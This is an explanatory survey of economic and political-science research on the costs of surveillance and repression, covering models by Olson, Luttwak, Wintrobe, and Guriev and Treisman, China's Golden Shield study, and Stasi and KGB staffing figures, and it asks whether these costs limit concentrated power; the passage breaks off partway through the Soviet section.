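# The costs of surveillance and repression, and whether they limit concentrated power

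## How the cost of control could limit concentrated power

The cost of control is what a ruler spends on police, informers, prisons and garrisons to watch and suppress his people, plus the wealth they don't produce because they are afraid. A state that defeats its rivals must still control its own subjects, and conquest gives it more of them. If controlling them costs more than the state gains from them, the concentration of power should stop by itself.

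In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) argues that hunter-gatherer bands had little or no reason to subjugate one another or keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to cover the cost of guarding him. With farming, output and population grew, and for most of the time between the first settled agriculture and the French Revolution, the great majority of people lived under autocrats who taxed them. On this account, the cost of control prevented domination until a new technology, farming, removed that obstacle.

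The same puzzle exists on a global scale. In *Growth and Expansion*, a chapter of *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin observed that a stronger state controls more, and what it controls makes it stronger. If nothing interrupted that loop, one state would end up ruling everyone. Gilpin argued that this hasn't happened because further expansion eventually costs more and returns less. That is plausible, but the absence of a world empire is weak evidence for it, since rival states have also fought to prevent one. The question is more pressing now that many people expect artificial intelligence to make repression cheaper, though *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts this only in part.

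### Surveillance, repression and their costs

Surveillance is gathering information on people or other agents to find threats to the ruler. Repression is punishing, disabling or intimidating opponents to keep power, and preventive repression does this before they act. Much of the research follows the definition in Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* (2007). Under this definition, a state represses when it uses or threatens physical sanctions against people or organisations on its territory, both to penalise them and to deter activities or beliefs it perceives as a challenge. Arresting a burglar does not count, because coercion is repression only when it violates freedoms such as speech and assembly, due process of law, or personal safety.

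Davenport includes spying under repression. Separating the two helps when counting costs, because finding an opponent and disabling him take different resources, and a state may be good at one and bad at the other. The security apparatus consists of the police, secret police, informers, troops and equipment that a ruler uses for surveillance and repression.

The direct cost of control is the people and money that the security apparatus uses. The indirect cost is the output, trust, innovation and information that a society loses to surveillance and repression. An informer's pay is a direct cost. If his colleagues suspect him and stop reporting machinery faults to their manager, the resulting damage is an indirect cost. Researchers can find traces of direct costs in payrolls and budgets, at least where archives survive. They mostly have to estimate indirect costs by comparing a heavily watched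 place with a similar place that the state watched less.

### Dominant powers and singletons

A dominant power is a state or other actor far stronger than any rival within its reach. It may still have rivals and face serious opposition at home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under this definition, the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

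A singleton need not be a tyranny. Under this definition, it could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. The first power in the definition already includes success at suppressing internal challengers, which is the task whose cost is in doubt. A world government that could not afford to suppress them would not be a singleton, or would soon stop being one. The definition therefore cannot settle whether control is affordable.

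Bostrom says that some types of singleton would bear a substantial cost from additional layers of bureaucracy and the resulting inefficiency. He gives no figure, but thinks the size of this cost, and whether the gains from worldwide coordination would exceed it, depend on the singleton's structure and technology and on the severity of the problems that only a singleton could solve. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and wasteful as a large human bureaucracy. He is discussing administration in general, so watching and repressing people would account for only part of the cost.

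### When more control is worth its price

In the simplest account of the limit, a ruler chooses how much control to exercise in the way economists assume a firm chooses how much to produce. Let q be the amount of control, B(q) its total benefit to the ruler and C(q) its total cost to him. He gains by extending control as long as the next unit adds more to B than to C, and he should stop where the two additions are equal. Gilpin assumes that states seeking to change the international system follow the same rule.

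It follows that a large total cost need not stop growth. Suppose a ruler holds ten provinces, and each yields 100 in taxes and costs 90 to police. Control eats nine tenths of his revenue, which sounds ruinous, yet an eleventh province on the same terms still leaves him 10 richer. Now suppose that each of the ten costs only 20, but the eleventh lies behind a mountain range and would cost 120. Control takes only a fifth of his revenue, and expansion stops anyway. (The cost of the eleventh has to include any effect on the other ten. A new province may shelter their rebels, or it may give the ruler a frontier that is easier to guard.)

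*Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee 2018) formally models how the cost of governing limits a ruler's reach. Two rulers, A and B, sit at opposite ends of a line, with people spread evenly between them. Each person would pay at most v for protection, courts and other services of government. Each ruler's cost of governing someone rises with distance, so his reach ends where that cost reaches v. If the two rulers' reaches don't meet, the people in the middle live in "ungoverned space". Better roads, armies or bureaucracies lower the cost and extend both rulers' reach. If A's cost stays below v along the whole line, cost doesn't limit his reach. Distance in the model can also represent how much a group differs from the ruler's core population.

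The model is only a loose guide to repression, because it deals with governing in general and its subjects choose whether to buy what a ruler offers. But it shows why a border is poor evidence that cost has stopped a ruler. When two rulers could each profitably govern the people in the middle, they compete for them and drive down what each can charge. If both value the future enough, they do better by dividing the territory at the point where their costs are equal. Each then stays out of land he could govern at a profit if the other were gone, so removing one ruler would lead the other to advance even though his cost per person had not changed.

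A ruler can also buy more control within his existing borders, for example by hiring another thousand informers to lower his risk of losing power. If keeping power is worth V to him, spending one more unit of money is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of overthrow by more than 1/V. If V is 10,000, lowering that risk by one in a thousand is worth 10 units. V includes avoiding whatever he would suffer after losing power, which for some rulers is prison or death.

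*The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (Eva Bellin, 2004) discusses cases that fit this reasoning. Even when a regime is able to shoot thousands of protesters, doing so can split the security forces, drive away foreign backers and destroy the regime's legitimacy at home. The Syrian government at Hama and the Chinese government at Tiananmen Square accepted those risks. Roh Tae Woo also faced mass demonstrations in South Korea in 1987, but he chose reform and later won the presidential election. Bellin argues that high risks do not deter an elite that expects reform to ruin it, but can persuade an elite that expects to survive reform to accept it. A few well-known cases cannot prove this, particularly because outsiders tend to infer an elite's fears from what it did.

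Whether cost limits repression also depends on the cost of the alternatives. In a survey of the research, *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence*, deMeritt (2016) describes repression as cheap relative to concessions, because a government can deploy the coercive forces it already has, whereas accommodating the opposition takes time and resources. This comparison leaves out the cost of building those forces, so it explains why a government with a large police force uses it but does little to show whether the force was worth building. deMeritt also notes that repression carries more political risk in a democracy, where voters can remove a government that they think has abused its power.

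### The ruler's account and the country's

Olson's theory shows how a ruler's gain differs from that of the people he rules. An autocrat who wants as much revenue as possible raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. If that tax rate gives him one third of national income, he spends on public goods such as roads until the last dollar adds three dollars to national income, because he receives only one of the three. The country would still gain from more roads after that point, but he would spend more on them than he got back in taxes.

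A ruler pays the whole direct cost of control out of his own revenue, but bears only part of the lost output. Suppose a surveillance programme costs him 10 to run, lowers national income by 60, and is worth 40 to him because it makes a revolt less likely. If he takes a third of national income in taxes, he loses 20 in revenue and 10 on the programme itself, and comes out 10 ahead. His subjects bear the other 40 of lost output. Evidence that repression harms an economy therefore does not by itself show that the ruler has a reason to stop. Whether the cost limits his power depends on his own gains and losses, and he can gain while the country grows poorer.

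### Choosing not to expand

Cost could limit a power in three ways. The first is that a ruler calculates that extending control isn't worth the expense and decides against it. The geographer Strabo, in his *Geography*, written in the early Roman Empire, makes this calculation for Britain. Rome already collected heavy duties on trade between Britain and Gaul. To extract tribute as well, it would need at least one legion and some cavalry, which would cost as much as the tribute brought in. It would also have to lower the duties and accept the risks of using force. Strabo rightly counts only what conquest would add to Rome's existing income. He may also have been trying to make Augustus's failure to invade look like a wise choice, and Rome later invaded anyway, in AD 43.

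A century later the historian Appian wrote in the preface to his *Roman History* that he had seen envoys in Rome offering their poor peoples as subjects, and that the emperor had refused them as useless. Yet the Romans spent more on some existing subjects than they received from them, because they thought it dishonourable to give them up. Expense could therefore discourage Rome from taking on new subjects without making it give up those it already had.

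To show that cost limits power in this way, a historian needs evidence about decisions, such as deliberations in which the expense mattered, or rulers who stopped where control became more expensive and advanced again when it became cheaper. The refusals that Appian describes are better evidence than a border, because those peoples were not resisting. Even then, a ruler's stated reasons may not be his real ones.

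### Running out of means

A ruler may also refuse to stop, or stop too late, and find that he can no longer pay. Gilpin, in *Equilibrium and Decline*, the next chapter of the same book, argues that dominant states tend towards this because, once expansion has reached its limit, the cost of defending the existing order tends to grow faster than the economy that supports it. But he lists military forces, the financing of allies, foreign aid and the upkeep of the international economy, and most of these expenses exist because of other states. His argument applies to internal repression only if the cost of repression also outgrows revenue, which needs separate evidence.

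Bellin's account of African states gives good reason to think that a security apparatus depends on money. In many of these states, long fiscal crises hollowed out the armies and security services. Soldiers went unpaid, equipment decayed, and democratic movements were able to press their demands. This does not show that repression used up the money, since a government can go bankrupt for many other reasons. To show that repression limits itself, one would need cases in which spending on control, or the economic damage from control, helped cause the shortage. Not every collapse follows this course, either. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had grown through the 1980s and had ample resources when the regime fell.

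### Falling behind a freer rival

The last and slowest possible limit is economic stagnation. Even if a ruler can balance his budget and thinks control is worth what he gives up for it, its indirect costs can hold back the economy year after year, until a less repressive state is richer and better armed. Bostrom lists several possible consequences of stagnation. Other states may overtake the stagnant state, invade it or intervene in it. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology from abroad may filter in, and the example of a more successful society may inspire reform or revolution.

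The evidence for this route has to come from comparisons between states over decades. It must show that repression slowed growth, not just that poor or threatened states repress more, and that the lag was large enough for a rival to use. A growing gap can also leave the ruler short of means if he tries to match his rival's army from a smaller economy. Both effects require a rival outside the ruler's control. Bostrom points out that these protective mechanisms would not operate in a bad singleton, and he thinks a singleton with good enough security technology might be perpetually stable.

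## How a ruler chooses between force, loyalty and persuasion

A ruler who wants to stay in power can spend money on police, on buying people's support, or on persuading them that he governs well. The cost of control depends on how he combines these. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, worked through a simple case in *The Economics of Repression*, an appendix to his handbook *Coup d'État*. He writes as if advising officers who have just seized power in a poor country and want to raise taxes without provoking a revolt.

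### Luttwak's price schedule

In Luttwak's imaginary country, output is worth $2,000 a head each year. The government takes $200 of this in tax, and a person needs $500 to survive, so in theory it could take another $1,300. People would overthrow it long before then, at what Luttwak calls the "political survival limit". But police and propaganda can move this limit. By spending $10 a head on them, the government can safely collect another $100 in tax. Further spending has less and less effect, so the next $100 might cost $20.

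Luttwak gives prices only for these two steps. If the price keeps doubling, the schedule looks like this, in dollars a head:

| Extra tax | Cost of making it safe | Gain from this step | Total spent | Total extra tax | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Second 100 | 20 | 80 | 30 | 200 | 170 |
| Third 100 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 300 | 230 |
| Fourth 100 | 80 | 20 | 150 | 400 | 250 |
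| Fifth 100 | 160 | −60 | 310 | 500 | 190 |

A ruler who wants money stops after four steps, having spent $150 to gain $400. He could still collect more tax, but the price of police and propaganda has risen so far that each extra dollar would cost him more than a dollar. His subjects therefore keep $1,400 a head, nearly three times what they need to survive.

Luttwak made up these numbers to illustrate the reasoning, and he leaves out the indirect cost by assuming that output stays at $2,000 however heavily the government taxes and frightens people. The fourth step earns the ruler only $20 a head, so if it damaged the economy enough to reduce his existing revenue by more than that, he would do better to stop after three.

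The stopping rule also assumes that the ruler wants a surplus, but some rulers want safety more. François Duvalier, who ruled Haiti from 1957 to 1971, spent almost all his tax revenue on the army, the police, propaganda and his own militia, the Tonton Macoutes. The propaganda promoted his supposed voodoo powers, and Luttwak thinks it cost almost as much as the militia. Haiti's economy did not develop, but Duvalier died in office and his son ruled for another fifteen years.

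Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana taxed heavily too, but he invested the money and never built a ruthless enough police force. Luttwak attributes his fall to the educated critics his own development programme had produced. He thinks China has long succeeded in combining efficient repression, extensive propaganda and rapid growth, and concludes that a ruler can replace one of these with another up to a point. Three hand-picked countries can't show which mix works best, but they do suggest that two rulers facing the same costs may use very different amounts of repression because they want different things.

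### The tinpot and the totalitarian

The economist Ronald Wintrobe built a formal model around this difference in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), which describes two extreme kinds of dictator. A "tinpot" wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office and use the rest for palaces, cars and Swiss bank accounts. A "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get.

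Both need loyalty as well as repression. *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (Wintrobe, 2001) explains this by the dictator's dilemma. People who fear a ruler hide what they think of him, so he never knows how much support he really has, and force alone does not make him safe. His subjects also have a problem, which Wintrobe describes in *A more general model*, a chapter of his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Each subject would gain little from overthrowing the ruler compared with the risk of trying, so each prefers to leave it to others. This helps the ruler a great deal, but doesn't rule out a palace plot, an army mutiny, a popular revolt or a foreign invasion.

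Islam and Winer (2001), in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, write the core of the model as

B = B(L, R)

where B is the ruler's power, L is loyalty and R is repression. More of either raises his power, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each also makes the other more effective. Loyalty means trust in the regime, and the ruler builds it up over time through co-optation, which is buying support with jobs, money, services or a share of power.

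The ruler pays for both repression and loyalty out of a limited budget. If a unit of repression costs p, a unit of loyalty costs s and he has M to spend, he can buy R units of repression and L units of loyalty only if pR + sL ≤ M. Capéau and a co-author apply the model to a country that exports a single crop. The ruler buys farmers' loyalty through the price he pays them, and spends the difference between that price and the world price on repression. If the crop sells for 100 abroad and he pays farmers 60, he has 40 left for repression. Paying them 70 wins more loyalty but leaves him only 30.

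People's loyalty to the regime depends on the rewards they expect, how well the economy is doing, and repression. A little repression increases loyalty, because contact with the opposition becomes dangerous and people turn to the regime instead. Severe repression reduces loyalty, because people who expect punishment to leave them much poorer invest less in their ties to the regime.

These assumptions imply that prosperity lowers repression under a tinpot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he stays in office as long as loyalty multiplied by repression comes to at least 100, and that he begins with 10 units of each. If a boom raises loyalty to 12, he needs only 8.3 units of repression and keeps the money he saves. If a slump cuts loyalty to 8, he needs 12.5. The slump raises repression by more than the boom lowers it, because the less loyalty he has, the more repression he needs to replace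 each unit he loses.

A totalitarian keeps adding repression until the loyalty it destroys reduces his power as much as the added repression increases it. Suppose each unit of repression destroys one unit of loyalty, so that L = 20 − R, and his power is again L times R. His power is greatest with 10 units of each. If a boom adds two units of loyalty at every level of repression, L becomes 22 − R, and his best choice is 11 of each. Prosperity therefore increases his repression, because the extra loyalty lets him repress more before his power starts to fall. If a slump instead removes two units, his best choice is 9 of each.

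Wintrobe adds two more types. A tyrant also seeks power but has few ways to win widespread loyalty, and he too represses more when the economy improves. Wintrobe puts the Duvaliers in this group. A "timocrat" rules for his people's benefit and eases repression when the economy improves, but a more ruthless rival can easily remove him. Most real dictators presumably have a mixture of these aims. According to a review in The Independent Review (1999), the dictator in Wintrobe's general model maximises a weighted average of power and personal consumption.

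A dictator can also choose badly. Wintrobe thinks the shah of Iran made the classic tinpot mistake when he relaxed repression as the economy worsened, according to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's book.

Tinpots and totalitarians stop repressing for different reasons. A tinpot stops because he already has enough power to keep his office, so mild repression under a tinpot is not evidence that he could not afford more. A totalitarian can seize whatever money the economy produces, and Wintrobe regards the supply of loyalty as the more important constraint on him. The loyalty he would lose by repressing more would not appear in any police budget.

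Islam and Winer tested the model on data from 128 countries between 1967 and 1992. They measured freedom with the Gastil indexes, which rate political rights and civil liberties from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). In the least free countries, which they treated as totalitarian, economic growth was associated with less freedom, as Wintrobe predicts. Economic decline was associated with more freedom in these countries, though only in some versions of the analysis. In countries in the middle of the scale, which they treated as tinpots, decline reduced freedom, as he also predicts. But growth seemed to reduce freedom in some tinpot regimes too, which contradicts his prediction.

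Islam and Winer had no direct information about what any ruler wanted, which is a basic weakness of their test. They sorted countries by how free they were in 1988, so a very brutal ruler who cared only about enriching himself would count as a totalitarian. They varied the boundaries between the groups to see whether this mattered, but a freedom score still measures a ruler's behaviour rather than his aims. The results give good reason to expect dictatorships to respond differently to growth, but only partial support for Wintrobe's explanation.

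### Persuading people that the ruler is competent

Luttwak groups spending on police and propaganda together, although they work differently. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) separate the two in a model of what citizens believe about their ruler. The ruler and an informed elite know whether he is competent at managing the economy and defending the country, but ordinary citizens have to infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and the independent media. If enough of them conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him.

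An incompetent ruler therefore has to divide a budget among five uses:

- propaganda that makes him look competent
- censorship of what the elite tells the public
- co-optation of the elite, so that it stays quiet
- police to put down an uprising
- the living standards by which citizens judge him

Every purchase on the list except the last leaves citizens worse off, through higher taxes or poorer public services. For example, a policeman assigned to intimidate journalists isn't solving crimes. Citizens who notice these effects think less of the ruler, so spending on control can turn them against him.

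Propaganda can work even though everyone knows that the ruler has a reason to lie. In the model, a competent ruler can show his competence without spending anything, whereas an incompetent one must pay to fake it and sometimes spends the money elsewhere. A convincing performance is therefore some evidence of competence, and citizens are right to give it some weight.

Censorship and co-optation, or paying the elite for their support, both keep bad news from the public, so a ruler who uses one needs less of the other. Guriev and Treisman find that both make propaganda more effective, and that repression can replace censorship, co-optation or propaganda. Their model has two stable outcomes, one in which the ruler pays the elite and one in which he censors the media. Which one occurs depends partly on whether members of the elite expect each other to take the money. Where both are possible, paying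 the elite gives the ruler better odds of survival. They compare Morocco, where the royal family has long relied on patronage and the state restricted the internet very little, with Iran, which had the world's strictest limits on internet content in Freedom House's 2013 ratings.

In the model, the ruler uses force against ordinary citizens only when paying the elite, censoring the media and spreading propaganda can no longer keep him in power. This holds only if force is "not too cost-effective". If repression were cheap enough relative to its effect, he could turn to it sooner, so the preference for persuasion depends on the relative costs of these methods and is not a permanent feature of modern dictatorship.

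Guriev and Treisman give several reasons for thinking that mass violence has become more damaging to the rulers who use it. In their model, it reveals that the ruler's other methods have failed, which makes him look weak. Outside the model, they believe that educated and professional security forces are more likely to refuse to carry out a massacre, that entrepreneurs may emigrate and that investors may withdraw their money. Development also leaves an incompetent ruler with more informed people to pay or censor, but Guriev and Treisman think it adds even more to the disadvantages of mass repression.

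They also report a large decline in mass killing, which they define as the intentional killing by state agents of at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group during a sustained period of violence. The share of non-democracies engaged in it fell from 22 per cent in 1975 to 6 per cent by 2012. (An earlier draft of the paper dates the 22 per cent figure to 1980.) The decline fits their account, but it is weak evidence that governments changed their methods because of cost. Many mass killings happen during civil wars, so a fall in the number of wars could produce the same trend. A government can also stop massacring people and jail more of them instead.

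Economic trouble should lead a ruler who relies on censorship to spend a larger share of his resources on censorship and propaganda. Guriev and Treisman point to Turkey, where growth fell from 7.8 per cent in 2010 to 0.8 per cent in 2012 and the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49. Wintrobe's tinpot also becomes harsher in a slump, but he is replacing lost loyalty with force, whereas Guriev and Treisman's ruler is trying to keep people from blaming him. Evidence from one country over two years isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

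### Repressing the public and the elite at once

A ruler's own associates may be more dangerous to him than the public. *Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris) cites a count in which coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The paper distinguishes "vertical" repression of ordinary citizens from "horizontal" repression, in which a ruler purges the elite. In its model the two are connected, because a ruler who purges members of the elite saves the money he was paying them but loses their help in keeping the public disorganised.

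The ruler moves first and chooses how much to spend on troops. The public then decides whether to revolt. Let S be the national wealth left after he has paid the elite and provided public services. To deter a revolt completely, he must spend

r = S × k / (1 + k)

on troops. The number k measures how attractive a revolt is. It rises with the public's ability to organise and with the share of national wealth that would survive the fighting, and it falls with the wages people give up when they rebel instead of working. The ruler's alternative is to spend half of S on troops and risk a revolt. If k is greater than 1, people do revolt, and he survives with probability 1/√k.

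Suppose S is 100 and a revolt would destroy a fifth of the wealth. If k is 2, complete deterrence costs 67 and leaves him 33. If he takes the risk instead, he spends 50 and has a 71 per cent chance of keeping four fifths of the remaining 50, which is worth about 28 on average, so he chooses deterrence. If the public is much better organised and k is 8, deterrence costs 89 and leaves him 11. Taking the risk gives him a 35 per cent chance of survival but is worth about 14 on average, so he takes it.

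The ruler could have paid the 89. Revolts happen in this model because he thinks complete safety isn't worth the price, even when he can afford it. But Bove and colleagues assume that a defeated ruler loses only his wealth. A ruler who expected prison or execution would keep paying for deterrence at a higher price.

Greater national wealth gives the public more reason to seize power, so the ruler spends more on troops. It also makes the elite's help more valuable to him, so he purges fewer of them and pays more of them. A larger paid elite leaves the public less able to organise, which lowers k. By the formula above, a ruler who deters revolt then spends more on troops in total but a smaller share of S, so he can repress the public more heavily and afford it more easily.

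Bove and colleagues tested this on up to 119 dictatorships between 1981 and 2003. Because a government's repression can affect its economy, they studied changes in wealth from oil discoveries, whose timing and size a government can hardly control. Larger and more valuable discoveries went with more killing, torture and political imprisonment of citizens, and with fewer purges. Discovering a giant oilfield by itself had no clear effect on the repression of citizens, though the largest such discoveries did go with fewer purges.

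The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the model's. In the same analysis, countries with higher income per head had less repression of citizens, which suggests that oil money and other wealth have different effects. A ruler can take oil revenue without much cooperation from the public, but most other income depends on people working, trading and investing. The data on purges are also poor because they come from newspaper reports and include the elimination of opponents who never belonged to the regime.

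### Why a ruler can't always buy people off

A ruler and his opponents should both prefer a settlement in which he pays them to stay quiet to a destructive revolt. Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, describes Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation of why such a settlement may fail. Poor people can seldom organise well enough to threaten a revolution, so the rich can promise them money while the threat lasts and stop paying once it has passed. The poor know this and may refuse the offer.

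In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the choice depends on inequality. When inequality is low, modest payments are enough to prevent a revolution. At intermediate levels, payments are not enough and repression would leave the rich worse off than sharing power, so they accept democracy. When inequality is high, the rich would lose so much under democracy that they choose repression. Debs reports that Christian Houle found little support for this pattern using what he considers a better measure of inequality. Even if the pattern does not hold, the problem of broken promises still gives rulers a reason to use force, even where buying people off looks cheaper.

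### Better information and the choice of targets in China

A ruler may also give benefits to the whole public because he doesn't know whom to arrest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) builds a theory of digital surveillance on this problem. Some opponents are radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and many more are moderates, who might join one. A large protest needs both. The ruler can prevent it by giving everyone benefits that keep the moderates content, or by finding the radicals and locking them up.

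Suppose a hypothetical county has 100,000 residents, of whom 100 are radicals. A benefit generous enough to keep the moderates from protesting costs 10 per resident, or 1 million, and jailing one person costs 2,000. If the police know who the radicals are, they can jail them all for 200,000, a fifth as much as the benefit. If only one arrest in ten catches a radical, they need 1,000 arrests to catch all 100, which costs 2 million, and the benefit is cheaper. Xu argues that paying the radicals individually would be a poor alternative because they ask a high price and may take the money and protest anyway.

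Better surveillance should therefore lead a ruler to make more targeted arrests and provide fewer general benefits. Xu limits this prediction to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar revenue.

Xu tested it with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase connected population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations, and added tools for monitoring the internet. If someone on a watch list booked a train to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police so they could stop him. Prefectures, the level of government above counties, completed the system at different times. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 of them, and Xu infers that these had finished the first phase by 2005 and the other 280 or so had not.

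Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, using budgets from 1994 to 2007 for about 2,860 counties. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between counties and of trends common to all of them. By this estimate, counties with the completed system spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have without it. The estimate is 3.6 per cent with a method that accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, and 6.9 per cent with a third method. Xu treats the first two estimates as upper and lower bounds.

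Spending on benefits grew more slowly than in the comparison group. In a separate calculation in yuan, security spending per county rose by about 28.8 million more than in the comparison group, while welfare spending rose by 30.7 million less and agricultural spending by 9.9 million less. Education spending rose by an estimated 4.3 million less, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference.

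Xu studied the second phase, which added street cameras, by comparing about 660 pilot counties and districts with the rest of the country. The pilots finished installing their cameras in 2008, 2010 and 2012, so an unrelated event in a single year could not easily explain all three changes. Xu counted political prisoners between 2006 and 2017 using a database kept by a United States government commission. The cameras were associated with roughly 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is unusually heavy. The pilots also had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7 per cent less grain than the comparison predicted, but school enrolment and the number of welfare centres showed no clear change.

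A simpler explanation is that spending on police left counties with less money for welfare. Xu replies that the reductions in benefits were about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending. That figure includes the uncertain estimate for education. Without that estimate, the difference is about 40 per cent, which still supports Xu's reply.

Another doubt is that the security budgets also pay for ordinary crime-fighting, and the data cover only two years after the first phase ended. The prefectures that won awards may also have had more ambitious police chiefs, who would have asked for more money anyway. Grain production is a questionable measure of co-optation, because places chosen for city cameras may have been losing farmland to construction. The data on prisoners are more convincing than the data on harvests, because arrests measure repression directly and the two groups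 of counties had similar trends before the last and largest group of pilots got its cameras.

The study does not show that control became cheaper overall. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, and the county budgets leave that expense out. A county could save money by switching from welfare to arrests while the country as a whole spent more.

The increase in arrests did not last either. By 2017, the pilot counties and the others had similar numbers of political prisoners. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to avoid surveillance, but could not test either explanation. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance in China also makes ordinary people follow rules more carefully, and that this effect weakens as people get used to it. If they are right, a ruler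 who judges a surveillance system by its early results will overestimate how useful it will be later.

### When cost stops a ruler

In all these models, cost affects how much a ruler represses and what kind of repression he uses. But a ruler who represses less doesn't necessarily have less power. A tinpot who can rely on his subjects' loyalty holds office as securely as one who needs a large police force, and the Chinese counties that had relied more on welfare were not under weaker control as a result.

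Cost limits a ruler's power only if the price of further control rises quickly. In Luttwak's country, taking the first extra $100 a head costs the ruler $10, and the price doubles with each further $100, so he stops at $400. If the price instead rises by $10 each time, he can profitably take $900, at a total cost of $450. If it stays at $10, he can take the whole $1,300, leaving people only the $500 they need to survive. The limit therefore depends on how fast the price rises, which the sources all assume rather than measure.

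A ruler's costs rise more slowly if he can switch methods than if he relies on only one. Luttwak's fifth step would secure $100 of tax but cost $160 in extra police and propaganda, so the ruler refuses it. If he could secure the same $100 with $60 of pensions for influential families, he would take the step. A steep rise in the price of repression therefore limits him only if his other methods have become expensive too.

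Costs are most likely to limit a ruler's power where spending on one method makes the others less effective. Wintrobe's totalitarian ruler reaches that point when further repression destroys the loyalty he also depends on. Guriev and Treisman's incompetent ruler may reach it when he has lowered living standards so much that he can no longer explain people's poverty through propaganda. More money from outside the domestic economy would help him, since he could pay for control without making his subjects poorer.

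## What security forces and informers cost in people and money

Luttwak invented his prices, but surviving payrolls and budgets of security forces record real ones. The total depends a great deal on what it includes.

### What to count

Police officers in a dictatorship arrest dissidents, but they also direct traffic and catch thieves, so counting all of them overstates the cost of repression and leaving them all out misses much of it. Prisons, courts and border guards raise the same problem. A censor may work for a newspaper or an internet company, so his salary doesn't appear in the state budget. Most informers have ordinary jobs and report only occasionally, so an informer shouldn't be counted the same as a full-time officer.

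The relative size of a security force also depends on what it is measured against. In an imaginary country of 10 million people, half of whom work, a secret police force of 50,000 employs 0.5 per cent of the population but 1 per cent of the workforce. If the force costs 1 billion a year, the state spends 20 billion and national output is 100 billion, it takes 5 per cent of the budget but 1 per cent of output. The share of output is the best guide to whether a country can afford its security apparatus, while the share of the budget shows how much other spending the ruler gives up to pay for it.

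Every state pays for some police, courts and prisons, so the cost of repression is only the amount beyond what a freer state with similar wealth and crime would spend.

### East Germany

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016) reports that the Stasi had around 85,000 regular staff and 175,000 informers in the 1980s, or about 0.5 and 1.05 per cent of the population. The historian Jens Gieseke puts the staff at 91,015 on 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened. His figure comes from the Stasi's own personnel statistics and appears in his volume of *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's handbook on the Stasi.

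Western publications in the 1980s guessed that the Stasi had about 25,000 staff. Erich Honecker, who led East Germany from 1971 to 1989, later claimed that his minister for state security, Erich Mielke, had told him 35,000. Gieseke doubts that Honecker knew so little. Outsiders who estimate the size of a secret police force today may be just as wrong as the Western publications were.

Only about 51 per cent of the Stasi's staff did intelligence or secret police work, even under a broad definition that includes managers and technicians. Guards made up 22 per cent, and many others were typists, drivers, medical staff or trainees. Officers whom the Stasi classed as "political-operational" were 15 per cent of the total.

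If about half of East Germans had jobs, the Stasi employed roughly 1.1 per cent of the workforce. If each employee, with a share of the buildings, cars and weapons, cost twice what an average worker produced, the Stasi would have used about 2 per cent of national output. This is a rough estimate, but the country's own planners could not easily have made a better one. In February 1989 the chairman of the State Planning Commission asked Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, for its total staffing and personnel costs. Mielke objected, and two senior party officials declared the request void.

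The Stasi also spied abroad and checked passports, which free countries pay for too, so some of its cost was not an extra cost of repression. But East Germany paid separately for its ordinary police and for the troops who stopped its citizens from leaving.

Cost did little to restrain the ministry's growth in good years. Its staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. It grew fastest during détente, when relations with the West were improving and more Western diplomats, journalists and visitors were entering the country. Gieseke finds no close connection between hiring and particular threats to the regime. He thinks only the supply of people and resources held the ministry back, and not by much, because it was outside the normal planning system.

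In January 1983, with the economy in serious trouble, Mielke ordered Stasi departments not to exceed their end-of-February staffing levels. His reasons included cuts in the money and materials planned for the ministry, a shortage of young people after years of low birth rates, and the security risk of having so many employees. Economic trouble slowed the Stasi's annual growth from about 4 per cent to a little under 2 per cent but did not make the ministry smaller, and staff numbers stopped rising only from 1987.

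### The Soviet Union and Romania

*Contracting for Counterintelligence* (Harrison, 2019) uses the archives of the KGB, the Soviet security police, to study its informers. In 1961, the KGB in Soviet Lithuania had 1,181 officers and staff, 2,904 "agents" and 2,531 "trusted persons", in a population of 2.7 million. Agents had signed an agreement and taken a code name, while trusted persons were people the KGB considered politically reliable who had signed nothing. The two groups together came to about 2 informers per 1,000 people, a ratio that doubled during the 1960s.

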